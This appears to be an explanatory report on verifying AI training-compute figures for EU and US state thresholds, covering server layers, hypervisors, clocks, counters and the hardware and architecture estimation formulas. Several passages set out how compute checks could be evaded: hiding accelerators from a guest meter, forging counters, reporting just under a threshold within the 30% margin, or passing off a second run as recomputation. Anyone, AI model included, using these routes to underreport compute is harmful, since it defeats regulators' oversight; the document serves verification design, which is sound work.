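# Verifying the compute used in AI training when the operating system cannot see all the hardware

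## The layers of a training server and who controls each

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Governments use it to pick out the models that deserve closer attention. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Compute verification means checking whether a reported figure for training compute is correct. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor or a foreign state. The operator is whoever runs the servers, either a cloud provider or the AI developer itself.

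The figure for training compute usually comes from the developer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that self-reports may be unreliable, because developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. Even an honest report can be wrong, because any program gets its information about the hardware from the layers beneath it, and on many servers one of those layers can hide some of the hardware. A meter that runs above that layer can work as designed and still produce a total that is far too low.

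Frontier training runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, usually GPUs (graphics processing units). They suit training because it consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and an accelerator does thousands of those multiplications in parallel. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload studies in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. The server's general-purpose processor (CPU) mainly organises the work. Missing accelerators can therefore change the total in a compute report a great deal, whereas a few missing CPU cores hardly affect it.

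Large training runs span thousands of servers because no single machine could finish in a useful time. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators 90 days at 34% of their peak rate. One H100 would need almost 15,000 years. With eight accelerators per server, a common layout, 60,000 accelerators fill 7,500 servers. The servers also have to exchange results throughout the run, which is why O'Gara and colleagues count high-bandwidth links between accelerators among the key requirements for training.

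### One server, from the top down

The training program is the top layer. It runs on the CPU, which schedules the work and sends small programs called kernels to the accelerators. Its logs record how many steps it has completed, how much data it has processed, how long each step took and how many accelerators took part. These logs are the most informative records of a run and also the easiest to edit, since the developer controls the files. A cloud provider cannot normally check them because, according to Heim and colleagues, providers by design do not retain or inspect a customer's code, data or training settings.

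The program runs on an operating system. On a virtualised server, this operating system runs inside a virtual machine, a software-defined computer with a share of the real one's cores, memory and devices. The operating system in the virtual machine and everything running on it are called the guest. The operating system provides several readings that a compute meter might use: the number of processor cores, the list of attached devices, the time of day, and each accelerator's power, clock speed and memory use, which it gets through the accelerator's driver.

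The hypervisor is the software layer that creates virtual machines, or guests, and determines which hardware each may see and use. The host is the physical server and the software that runs directly on it. *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* (Chandramouli, 2018), a guideline from the US standards agency NIST, lists five baseline functions of a hypervisor platform, two of which are directly relevant to compute reports. One is isolating virtual machines, which includes scheduling them on the CPU and managing their memory. The other is controlling devices, including which virtual machine may use which device. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the server design of Amazon's cloud business, in which the hypervisor partitions the CPU and memory and assigns accelerators to virtual machines. The readings at this layer therefore record which guest was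 allocated which cores, memory and accelerators, and for how long.

The next layer is the host management software, which directs the hypervisor. It accepts a customer's request, finds free hardware, starts and stops virtual machines, monitors the servers' health and produces the bill. In Chandramouli's account, the management console usually runs on top of the hypervisor as a privileged virtual machine, whereas AWS runs this software on a separate card with its own processor. In both cases it counts as a layer below the guest, because it can start or stop the guest but the guest cannot start or stop it. It records what a provider needs to run its business: the hardware configuration a customer requested, the hours of use, temperature, power and network status. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, a central service at AWS also collects performance figures and command logs from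 each server at intervals.

Firmware is vendor-supplied code stored in a device, and it runs beneath both the operating system and the hypervisor. The main board has firmware, and so do the accelerators, the network cards and the small management controller that lets staff restart a server remotely. Firmware readings include the components the server finds when it starts, sensor values, and a record of the code it started with, which attestation turns into a signed statement. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, a page from a firmware security project, notes that an attack at this level can escape ordinary security measures because it operates below the operating system. NIST observes that the firmware of many devices rarely or never changes, but cloud servers are different. AWS, for example, updates the firmware on its cards while customers' jobs are running. Control of the firmware in a data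 centre therefore depends largely on who may install updates.

The CPU and the accelerators do the computing. Each accelerator contains performance counters, circuits that count events such as instructions executed or data moved to and from memory. Heim and colleagues regard these counters as a direct measurement of the operations a workload uses, which no other reading on the server provides. But reading the counts from outside the chip requires firmware, a driver and usually a tool from the chip's vendor.

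The last layer is the power and network connections. A meter on the power feed or a counter in a network switch needs no software on the server. Power draw rises sharply when a server starts to work, and traffic between servers indicates which ones are working on the same job. Both measures are indirect. For example, power consumption does not rise in proportion to arithmetic, so estimating operations from power readings requires calibration for the particular device.

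### Who can alter a reading

Whoever controls the layer where a reading originates, or any layer between that layer and the reader, can therefore alter the reading. Most judgements about a compute report depend on this rule.

When an auditor's program inside a guest reads an accelerator's instruction counter, the value passes from the chip through the accelerator's firmware, the device access granted by the hypervisor, and a driver in the guest's operating system. Anyone who controls one of these layers can change what the program receives. Monfared and colleagues likewise conclude that, on current products, a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log that would expose the change.

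Whether a reading can be trusted depends on the route it takes to the verifier, not just on the depth of the layer it comes from. When a cloud provider reads traffic figures from its own switch, the figures never pass through the customer's guest, so the customer cannot edit them. But if the company under investigation operates the switch and copies the figures into a spreadsheet for the regulator, the company could change them, and the regulator has to trust that it didn't.

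A customer who cannot alter the provider's power meter can still reshape a training job so that it looks less like training. Heim and colleagues think this is possible for power, network and utilisation readings, though it would likely make the job substantially less efficient. The readings would still be accurate, but someone could draw the wrong conclusion from them. Forging a counter's readings does not slow the job, so forgery is more attractive to anyone with the access to do it.

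Cryptography only partly limits a layer's control over what other layers see. If a device signs a reading with a key that no other layer holds, the layers above can withhold the reading but cannot change it unnoticed. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the guest's memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it. But *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the hypervisor still controls resource management. The guest therefore still cannot see an accelerator that the hypervisor never assigned to it.

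### Three arrangements

A developer knows how many accelerators its own training job uses, because its engineers set the number when they start the run and the program divides the work accordingly. An accelerator that the job cannot reach does none of the job's arithmetic, so the problem is not a hypervisor hiding accelerators from the developer. Hidden accelerators add to anyone's training compute only if other software on the host, or in another guest, is using them.

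Hidden hardware can mislead a verifier that relies on a meter inside one guest. The meter counts only the accelerators visible to that guest, so it misses work on the rest of the server. A developer that runs the whole server still knows the true number of accelerators.

A hypervisor can hide hardware only from the guests that run on it. A tenant in a rented virtual machine cannot use the provider's hypervisor to hide hardware from the provider, which assigned the accelerators and charges for them by the hour. Heim and colleagues rate the configuration a customer requested, and the hours it was in use, as highly difficult or impossible for the customer to alter.

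So the first thing to establish about any compute report is who ran the hypervisor beneath the software that produced it.

| Arrangement | Who controls the hypervisor | Who could mislead whom |
|---|---|---|
| Developer rents virtual machines from an independent cloud provider | The provider | The provider could mislead a meter in the guest, and so the verifier. The developer could give the verifier false logs, but could not hide accelerators from the provider. |
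| Developer rents whole servers | The developer, if it installs one | The developer could mislead a meter in a guest it creates, and so the verifier. It could not hide from the provider which servers it rents. |
| Developer owns and runs its cluster | The developer | The developer could mislead the verifier at any layer it runs. No outside provider holds a second record. |

In the first arrangement, the provider could falsify its records but probably has little reason to underreport compute, which is what would worry a regulator. It earns money on every accelerator-hour, so an undercount in its billing records would reduce its revenue. This holds only while the provider is independent of its customer. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that many prominent AI companies either were large cloud providers or had strategic partnerships with one, naming OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's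 with Amazon and Google. A verifier should ask what a provider stands to gain from its customer's success before treating the provider's records as independent evidence.

Customers who rent whole servers, which the industry calls bare metal, control the hypervisor layer. AWS says that customers on its bare-metal machines can run their own hypervisor or none. All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020), a post on the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, describes VMware running its own hypervisor, ESXi, on rented Amazon servers. Zhou and colleagues called bare-metal cloud a niche in 2023 because dedicated hardware is expensive, but that reason is weaker for frontier training, where one job fills whole servers anyway. Oracle's *GPU Instances* lists accelerators both as virtual machines and as bare metal, in clusters of up to 131,072 GPUs, so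 bare metal is available at the scale of frontier training.

A provider that gives up the hypervisor still controls the network, as Heim and colleagues note, and it knows which servers it has rented to whom and for how long. It may also keep control of the firmware. AWS says that on its machines a dedicated security chip prevents the main processors from updating firmware in bare-metal mode, and that it can still control the main board through a private connection to the board's management controller. A verifier should not assume that every provider has built an equivalent. The provider can say how much hardware the developer had, but much less about how heavily the developer used it. Heim and colleagues list accelerator utilisation and performance counters as difficult to collect on bare metal, since the customer is responsible for all the software on the server.

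A developer that owns its cluster controls the guest, the hypervisor and the management software, decides which firmware updates to install, and usually reads the power meters and switches as well. Almost every reading that reaches the verifier has therefore passed through systems the developer controls. Monfared and colleagues describe four settings according to which components a verifier can trust, and an owned cluster may well fall into the hardest, in which neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme, which relies on cloud providers as intermediaries between developers and regulators, is weaker here because the developer and provider are essentially the same entity. They suggest that regulators may need whistleblower schemes, direct inspections, or prudential rules like those financial supervisors apply to corporations that run their own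 banks.

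## What a compute report counts and how the figure is calculated

### The thresholds in law

European Union law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The presumption classes the model as having systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to calculate the total. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who do not comply with the law.

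A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. Developers usually learn this well before the run reaches the threshold, because they have to reserve the hardware in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the training compute before the main training run starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that developers typically know one to three weeks before that run begins that the model will meet the threshold.

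The first figure a regulator receives is often a forecast, based on a planned number of accelerators and their expected speed rather than on counter readings. The developer must give the figure to two significant digits and describe how it made the estimate. If the forecast is below the threshold, the developer must track its actual use during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed it.

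Two US states have set a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold and also counts computation after the original run, according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original version had a second test, compute costs above $100 million, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version follows California's definition.

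Both states also single out large developers, using a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, but a developer below the compute threshold is not a frontier developer, whatever it earns. A company that only hosts other developers' models is not one either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's duties therefore fall on the company that trained the model, even where a cloud provider has better records of the hardware. At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

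### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, the long initial run on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows on more specialised data. A developer that uses a model to generate private training data must also count the compute used to generate that data, including any samples it discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. A developer that combines existing models into a new one must also count the compute used to train them.

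Developers can leave out compute used for evaluations and safety tests, for exploratory research that produced only knowledge for their staff, and for generating publicly accessible synthetic data. They can also leave out compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, the compute that trained the larger model does not count. Calculations that the accelerators repeat to save memory do not count either.

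Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower definition. They would count only computation that directly updates the final model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or produces training signals specific to that model. This would exclude most synthetic data generation, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list it among the activities to count. The choice of definition can greatly change the total. In their example, a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger model. They would by default count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25 FLOP, and they admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. Under the Commission's wording, the figure would apparently be the sum, 10^26 FLOP.

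All these rules classify computation by its purpose, which a device list or a counter does not show. An accelerator running safety tests for a week does much the same arithmetic as one generating training data for a week, but only the data generation counts. The developer has to use its own job records to decide which accelerator-hours to count. A verifier therefore has to check both the number of hours and how the developer classified them.

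### The hardware method

The Commission lets developers choose their method and describes two. The hardware method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of accelerators, and L is the time they were in use, in seconds. H is the peak rate of one accelerator, in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak rate that the run achieved. If the number of accelerators changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

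For example, a cluster of 500 servers, each with 8 Nvidia H100 accelerators, trains a model for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The Commission's worked example uses a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second for an H100. That rate applies to 16-bit number formats such as BF16, which are common in training.

- Accelerators: 500 × 8 = 4,000
- Time: 90 days = 7,776,000 seconds
- Training compute: 4,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP

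This run exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and reaches about an eighth of the threshold in California and New York. At a steady pace, it would pass the EU threshold on day 74. But the two-week notification period starts when the developer knows the run will pass the threshold, which it could have calculated from its plans before training began.

### The architecture method

The architecture method starts from the model's design and counts the operations that training requires. For a large language model of the usual kind, a dense transformer, the Commission gives this approximation:

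C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words or word fragments into which the developer splits the text. A dense model uses every parameter for every token.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model processes the text and makes its predictions, which takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, the program works out how each parameter should change, which takes about four. A dense model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10.25 trillion tokens, would therefore need 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the 500-server example.

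A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so Erben and colleagues count only the parameters that are active for each token. A verifier who multiplied by the total number of parameters would get a figure that is much too high. The formula also leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of only about 6%. They warn that the simple formula would no longer be accurate enough if most training moved to texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

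### Which inputs a hidden accelerator would falsify

Both formulas multiply their inputs, so a percentage error in any one input produces the same percentage error in the total. If a program inside a guest virtual machine collects the inputs, some of them depend on which hardware the hypervisor exposes to the guest.

| Input | Where software usually gets it | Effect of an accelerator hidden from the guest |
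|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators (N) | The guest's device list, or the settings of the training job | The device list is too short. |
| Time in use (L) | Job logs, with times from the guest's clock | No effect on the hours of visible accelerators. The hidden one's hours are missing. |
| Peak rate (H) | The vendor's data sheet, looked up by the model name the driver reports | None, unless the hidden accelerator is of a different type and so changes the average. |
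| Utilisation (U) | The chips' counters, or the training speed in the job's log | Counters cover only visible accelerators. A figure based on the speed of the whole job is too high. |
| Parameters (P) | The model's configuration file | None. |
| Training tokens (D) | The training log | None if the log covers the whole job. A separate job on the hidden accelerator is missing. |

Hidden hardware therefore affects the architecture method much less, as long as the hidden accelerators work on the declared run. But both inputs come from files the developer can edit, and the method cannot detect an undeclared second run.

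A verifier who receives both estimates should ask how the developer measured utilisation. Many developers use model FLOP utilisation, which Erben and colleagues describe as the speed at which the job processes tokens divided by the highest speed the hardware could reach with that model. In the two formulas, this is 6 × P × D divided by N × L × H. If the developer puts this value into the hardware formula, N, L and H cancel out and leave 6 × P × D. The two estimates then agree exactly whatever number of accelerators the developer reports, so their agreement is no evidence that the number is right. The hardware method is an independent check only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, such as the chips' own counters.

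A wrong device count can still show up in this case as an implausible utilisation figure. If the guest detected only some of the accelerators that did the work, the job would appear to run unusually fast for the hardware it counted.

### What the 30% margin allows

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The margin is meant to allow for cases where compute is hard to estimate precisely, for example before training has finished. Developers are still expected to document their assumptions and the uncertainty in their estimates.

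The Commission measures the 30% error margin from the reported figure rather than the true one. For the 500-server run, a report of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would cover any true total from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25. A report of 9.5 × 10^24 would cover any total up to 1.235 × 10^25, which just includes the run's true total of 1.23 × 10^25. So a developer could report a figure below the legal threshold of 10^25 for a run that was 23% above it and still be within the margin.

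The words "best judgement" limit how a developer can use the margin. A developer that has worked out 1.23 × 10^25 cannot honestly report 9.5 × 10^24 just because the margin is wide enough. But a verifier who sees only the final number cannot tell whether the developer estimated cautiously or chose a figure that would fall below the threshold, so the documented assumptions matter most for reports just under it.

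### Why honest figures differ

The gap between an accelerator's peak rate and the rate it delivers is the largest source of uncertainty in most hardware estimates. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training at 20% to 60%. Accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also list slow links between chips, overheating and faults as causes. Their company is developing a metering system, so they have an interest in showing that data sheets are inadequate, but these causes are common.

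In the 500-server example, utilisation of 20% to 60% gives totals from 6.2 × 10^24 to 1.85 × 10^25 FLOP. The run crosses the EU threshold at about 32.5% utilisation, so someone who knows the exact number of accelerators and the exact dates could still be unable to tell whether it exceeds the threshold. The Commission assumed 50% in its own examples, where it had the accelerator-hours but apparently no measured utilisation. On that assumption, this run would total 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP.

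The number format can change an estimate by a factor of two, because halving the number of bits typically doubles an accelerator's peak rate. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. If the 500 servers trained in 8-bit format and still reached 40% of the higher peak, they would perform about 2.46 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 90 days. A verifier who used the 16-bit peak would calculate only half that amount. Real runs often mix formats. Where a verifier cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the least precise format, a cautious choice that may overstate the total.

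Failed runs appear in hardware records but not in a count based on the final model. If the team spent 20 days on a run and then scrapped it, the cluster's records would include about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP that did not go into the finished model. Erben and colleagues would leave out discarded runs. The Commission excludes research that helped only through what people learned from it, which probably covers many discarded runs, but its annex does not mention runs that crash and restart. An accelerator failed about every three hours during Llama 3's training, yet Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only 1%. A developer that blames crashes for a 20% gap between the two counts should therefore be able to show much more than routine failures.

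### Recomputation

Accelerators can also do far more arithmetic than the developer has to report, even when nothing fails. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so training programs often discard some and recalculate them when needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the term "model FLOP" for the operations that the model's training requires, each counted once. Hardware FLOP also include the repeats. Each count has its own utilisation rate, and a counter inside the chip gives the higher one because it records everything the chip executed.

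Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of an operator that declares 10^25 FLOP for a training run in which its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25 because of heavy recomputation. The lower figure is correct under the Commission's guidelines, which do not require developers to count recomputation. California's definition, as Orrick summarises it, lists what to include and does not mention recomputation.

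The factor of 1.5 is illustrative and rather high. Repeating the entire forward pass once adds two operations to the usual six, an increase of a third. If the 500-server run did this, the chips would execute about 1.64 × 10^25 FLOP for a reportable total of 1.23 × 10^25, and utilisation measured at the chips would be 53% instead of 40%. Accurate counters on every chip would then show a total 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP higher than the figure in an honest report.

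This gap is large enough to hide the training of a second, smaller model. An operator could attribute that run's arithmetic to recomputation, and the verifier could not detect this from the totals alone. To work out how large the gap should be, the verifier needs to know which results the program discards and recalculates.

### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues find that the two methods give similar results when developers disclose all the inputs. They compare 23 pairs of estimates from the research group Epoch AI's database and report a difference of 1.4 times, plus or minus 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods typically agreed, and differed by a factor of two at most, even though the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. These comparisons don't measure how accurate either method is, and Erben and colleagues stress that both produce only approximations.

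Estimates of the same training run made by different methods typically differ by a factor of 1.4, so two careful people could differ by more than the 30% error the Commission allows in a single report.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. But they recommend that developers report both estimates and use the harmonic mean, a type of average that gives more weight to the smaller number. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation and accepts a single method. A drawback of the harmonic mean is that a developer near a threshold could stay under it by understating only one of the two estimates. For example, if the hardware estimate were 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP and the architecture estimate 0.8 × 10^25, the ordinary average would be just above the EU threshold, but the harmonic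 mean would be just below it, at 0.97 × 10^25.

Comparing the estimates takes little work, and the EU regulator already has the power to request the inputs. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. This test is so loose that a developer could leave four-fifths of its accelerators out of the hardware estimate and the result would still be within a factor of five of an accurate architecture estimate. A tighter limit would catch more false reports but would also flag honest ones, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison cannot detect fraud, since the developer supplies the numbers for both estimates. They write that direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

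## How a hypervisor changes what the guest can see and count

When an operating system starts, it finds out what hardware it is running on. It gets this information from the hardware on an ordinary server, but from the hypervisor in a virtual machine. The hypervisor can give the guest a shorter list of cores and devices than the server contains, a clock that differs from real time, and counters that leave out some events. Most of these differences have ordinary technical or commercial reasons. Some don't affect a compute report, but others can cause a large undercount.

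### How a guest finds its hardware

An operating system learns about its processor by running an instruction called CPUID, which returns the processor's model, features and core layout. It finds accelerators, network cards and other devices by searching the PCI bus, which connects them to the processor.

Chipmakers have built in a way for the hypervisor to intervene. According to Intel's processor manual, certain instructions cause a "VM exit" when a guest runs them. The processor suspends the guest and switches to the hypervisor, which works out a result, passes it to the guest and lets the guest continue. On Intel processors, CPUID always causes a VM exit, so a program in the guest cannot get around the hypervisor by running the instruction itself.

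Szefer, Keller and colleagues point out in *Eliminating the Hypervisor Attack Surface for a More Secure Cloud* that the hypervisor can return CPUID values that differ from those of the real processor. The virtualisation software also emulates the PCI bus, even when the provider has dedicated a physical device to the guest. If an accelerator is missing from the emulated bus, the guest's driver cannot connect to it, and monitoring tools that rely on the driver cannot list it.

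VM exits happen constantly. Szefer and colleagues started a Linux guest on Xen, a widely used hypervisor, and counted about 9.7 million exits in the first 75 seconds. Even an idle guest caused about 600 per second. So a verifier cannot treat a VM exit as a sign of tampering.

A guest can often detect a hypervisor beneath it. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, puts its name in the values that the CPUID instruction returns. But Costa warns in *KVM CPUID bits* that software on the host can mask some or all of KVM's entries before the guest starts, so a missing entry does not prove that a program is running directly on the hardware. Small timing differences can also reveal a hypervisor, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Timekeeping Virtualization for X86-Based Architectures*. The guest cannot learn from either clue how many accelerators the hypervisor has assigned elsewhere.

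### Virtual cores and physical cores

A guest sees virtual cores, which may differ in number from the physical cores behind them. Many processors can run two streams of instructions on each core, and cloud providers usually sell each stream as a virtual core. A guest with 96 virtual cores may therefore have 48 physical ones.

A hypervisor can also create more virtual cores than the server has physical cores and switch between them many times a second. *Mechanism for resource utilization metering in a computer system* (Clark, Fleischman and colleagues, 2019), an AMD patent, describes a virtual processor as an amount of processing power that could come from different cores or even different servers.

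The largest clouds mostly avoid sharing cores in this way. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that almost every virtual machine on Amazon's and Microsoft's services had whole physical cores to itself. The main exception was "burstable" machines, which providers sell cheaply for work that is idle most of the time. So on a rented training server, the number of virtual cores is usually a fair guide to how many physical cores the guest has, but not to how many the server has.

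### Why providers hide cores

Cloud customers choose and pay for a machine of a fixed size. A customer who rents 32 cores on a 64-core server sees 32, and the provider can sell the rest to someone else. Providers also keep some cores for the host, which has to start and stop guests, handle storage and network traffic, and monitor the server.

Security is another reason to give each customer separate cores. Two programs that share a core also share small memories and other circuits inside it, and attackers have repeatedly used these to steal data. *Sharing is leaking* (Castes and Baumann, 2024) reviewed more than 30 processor vulnerabilities disclosed since 2018. Only one leaked data between cores badly enough for the processor's vendor to issue a security advisory. Separate cores therefore block nearly all of the known attacks.

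Core slicing, a research design by Zhou and colleagues, divides a server into slices, each with its own cores, memory and virtual devices. Small additions to the hardware prevent a slice from reaching anything outside it, and a manager on a separate core starts and stops the slices. No hypervisor runs beneath the guest, which controls its cores completely but can use only its own slice of the server. Even if a verifier confirms that there was no hypervisor, the software may therefore not have been able to see all the hardware. Zhou and colleagues built two prototypes, but the one for x86 processors, which most servers use, lacks the security protections.

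Core gapping, which Castes and Baumann propose for confidential virtual machines, keeps the hypervisor but runs it on different cores from the guest. Firmware that both the host and the guest trust ties each of the guest's virtual cores to one physical core and stops the hypervisor from running them elsewhere. When the guest needs the hypervisor, it sends a request to a core outside its own set. The prototype, for Arm processors, performed about as well as ordinary virtual machines. Attestation of this firmware could give a verifier good evidence that a guest had its cores to itself, but no evidence of what the other cores were doing.

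A guest may therefore see only 104 of a server's 112 cores for ordinary reasons. A verifier who finds such a gap should ask what the other eight cores were used for, but the gap alone is weak evidence of concealment.

### Clocks

The hardware method multiplies by the time the accelerators were in use, which often comes from the guest's clock. Operating systems commonly measure time with the processor's time stamp counter, which counts at the rate of the processor's clock. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Intel and AMD processors let the hypervisor intercept a guest's reads of this counter or add a fixed amount to the value the guest receives.

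KVM also provides a clock for its guests. *KVM-specific MSRs* (Costa, 2010) describes how the hypervisor writes a recent time into the guest's memory, together with the factor for converting counter ticks into nanoseconds. The guest then calculates the current time from these values and the time stamp counter. This allows for the fact that the provider can move a guest to a server whose counter runs at a different speed, but the guest still relies on the layers below it for all the inputs.

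Guest clocks can also go wrong without anyone interfering. Some operating systems keep time by counting regular timer signals, and they fall behind when the hypervisor is running something else and the signals pile up. VMware's guide to its own hypervisors (2008) calls the time such a guest sees "apparent time". These hypervisors let the guest's timers fall behind real time and then run them fast to catch up. Once the backlog exceeds 60 seconds, they stop catching up, and a separate tool resets the clock if the customer has installed and enabled it. A guest resumed after being suspended starts with the time at which it stopped, until something corrects it.

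These errors are usually tiny compared with the length of a training run. VMware puts the drift of ordinary hardware timers at up to 100 parts per million, which over a 90-day run comes to 13 minutes, or 0.01%. To cut the reported time by 10%, a guest's clock would have to lose nine days. A verifier could easily detect this loss by comparing the start and end of the job with dated records from outside the server.

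A slow clock shortens the recorded time, but it also makes the job appear to process more tokens per second. These two errors cancel out, leaving the total unchanged, if the developer calculates utilisation from that speed, but not if utilisation comes from the accelerators' own readings.

### Steal time

A guest that shares its cores loses time whenever the hypervisor gives a core to something else. Steal time measures this loss. Costa defines it as the time during which a virtual core did not run, excluding idle time. If a guest had work for ten seconds and the hypervisor ran it for nine, the steal time is one second.

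The guest cannot measure steal time itself because it is not running when the time is lost. The hypervisor writes the figure into the guest's memory at intervals it sets. *Paravirtualized KVM features*, part of the manual for QEMU, a program that sets up virtual machines, lists steal time and the KVM clock among the features that are on by default, but the host controls whether the guest gets them. A steal time of zero can mean that the guest had its cores to itself or that the host did not report the loss.

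Steal time is also weak evidence of training compute, because it covers only CPU cores and does not show who used the lost time or for what. A high figure could explain why a job ran slowly, since accelerators sit idle when the CPU is late in sending them work. A high figure would be unusual on a rented training server, where the guest normally has its cores to itself, and would justify asking the provider what else was running.

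### Performance counters

CPU cores, like accelerators, have performance counters. When several guests take turns on a core, the hypervisor has to decide which events belong to which guest. In *Virtualizing Performance Counters* (2011), Serebrin and Hecht of VMware described how the company planned to do this. At that time, most hypervisors did not let guests use the counters at all.

Serebrin and Hecht illustrate the difficulty with CPUID, an instruction the hypervisor has to carry out for the guest. If the counters stop while the hypervisor works, CPUID appears to have taken no time and may not be counted. If the counters keep running, the total includes all the instructions the hypervisor executed to produce the answer. They combine the two approaches, counting CPUID as one instruction but including all the clock cycles it took in the guest's total. Every counter stops when the hypervisor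 switches to another guest.

Hypervisors can therefore report different numbers for the same program even when nobody has tampered with the counts. The differences should be small for heavy computation, which rarely needs the hypervisor. Serebrin and Hecht report that their test results on physical and virtual machines matched closely. A more important limitation for a compute report is that a counter which stops whenever the guest stops cannot record work done outside that guest.

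Clark and colleagues propose counters that the processor would save each time a guest stopped and reload when it resumed. They say the counters could track floating-point operations, among other things, and they intend the records for billing and for checking that customers get what they paid for. A provider would then have a usage record for every guest, but a verifier would still need all of those records. In some versions of the design, the hypervisor also saves and restores the values itself.

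### The same core measured from three places

Anuket, an open-source project for telecoms infrastructure, compared CPU readings from the host, the hypervisor and the guest in March 2017. The guest had two virtual cores. In one test, the engineers reserved two physical cores for the guest and tied each virtual core to one of them. In the other, they left the physical cores open to the host's software. The host and guest recorded every second how busy a core was, and the hypervisor reported about every ten seconds how much processor time it had given the virtual core.

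The averages below come from the readings that Anuket published for one core, over 90 seconds with reserved cores and 100 seconds without.

| Where the reading was taken | Reserved cores | Shared cores |
|---|---|---|
| Host | 0.46% busy | 0.68% busy |
| Hypervisor | 0.42% busy | 0.31% busy |
| Guest | 0.40% busy | 0.09% busy |

With reserved cores, the three readings nearly agreed. Readings for a single second could still differ a lot. In one second the guest recorded 11% and the host 4%, and in the next they recorded 0% and 7%. The two programs took their readings a fifth of a second apart, so they divided a short burst of work differently between those two seconds. Over the ten seconds around the burst, all three averages were between 1.3% and 1.4%.

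When cores were shared, the host recorded more than seven times as much activity as the guest. This is expected, because the host's figure covers everything that ran on the physical core, while the guest's covers only its own work. The guest may also have run part of the time on a different physical core.

The machine was almost idle in both tests, so the readings differed by a fraction of one per cent of a core. The tests do not show how much the readings would differ on a busy server, and Anuket did not test accelerators. Still, the comparison suggests that a verifier should first find out whether the guest had exclusive use of its cores, and then compare averages over minutes or hours rather than individual readings.

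### Accelerators

A hypervisor can assign a whole accelerator to one guest. Szefer and colleagues explain that the virtualisation layer then only has to hand over the device and later take it back, without emulating it. The guest's driver communicates with the real chip, so the model name, memory, power, clock speed and utilisation it reports describe the whole device. Large training jobs normally use this arrangement because they need each accelerator's full capacity.

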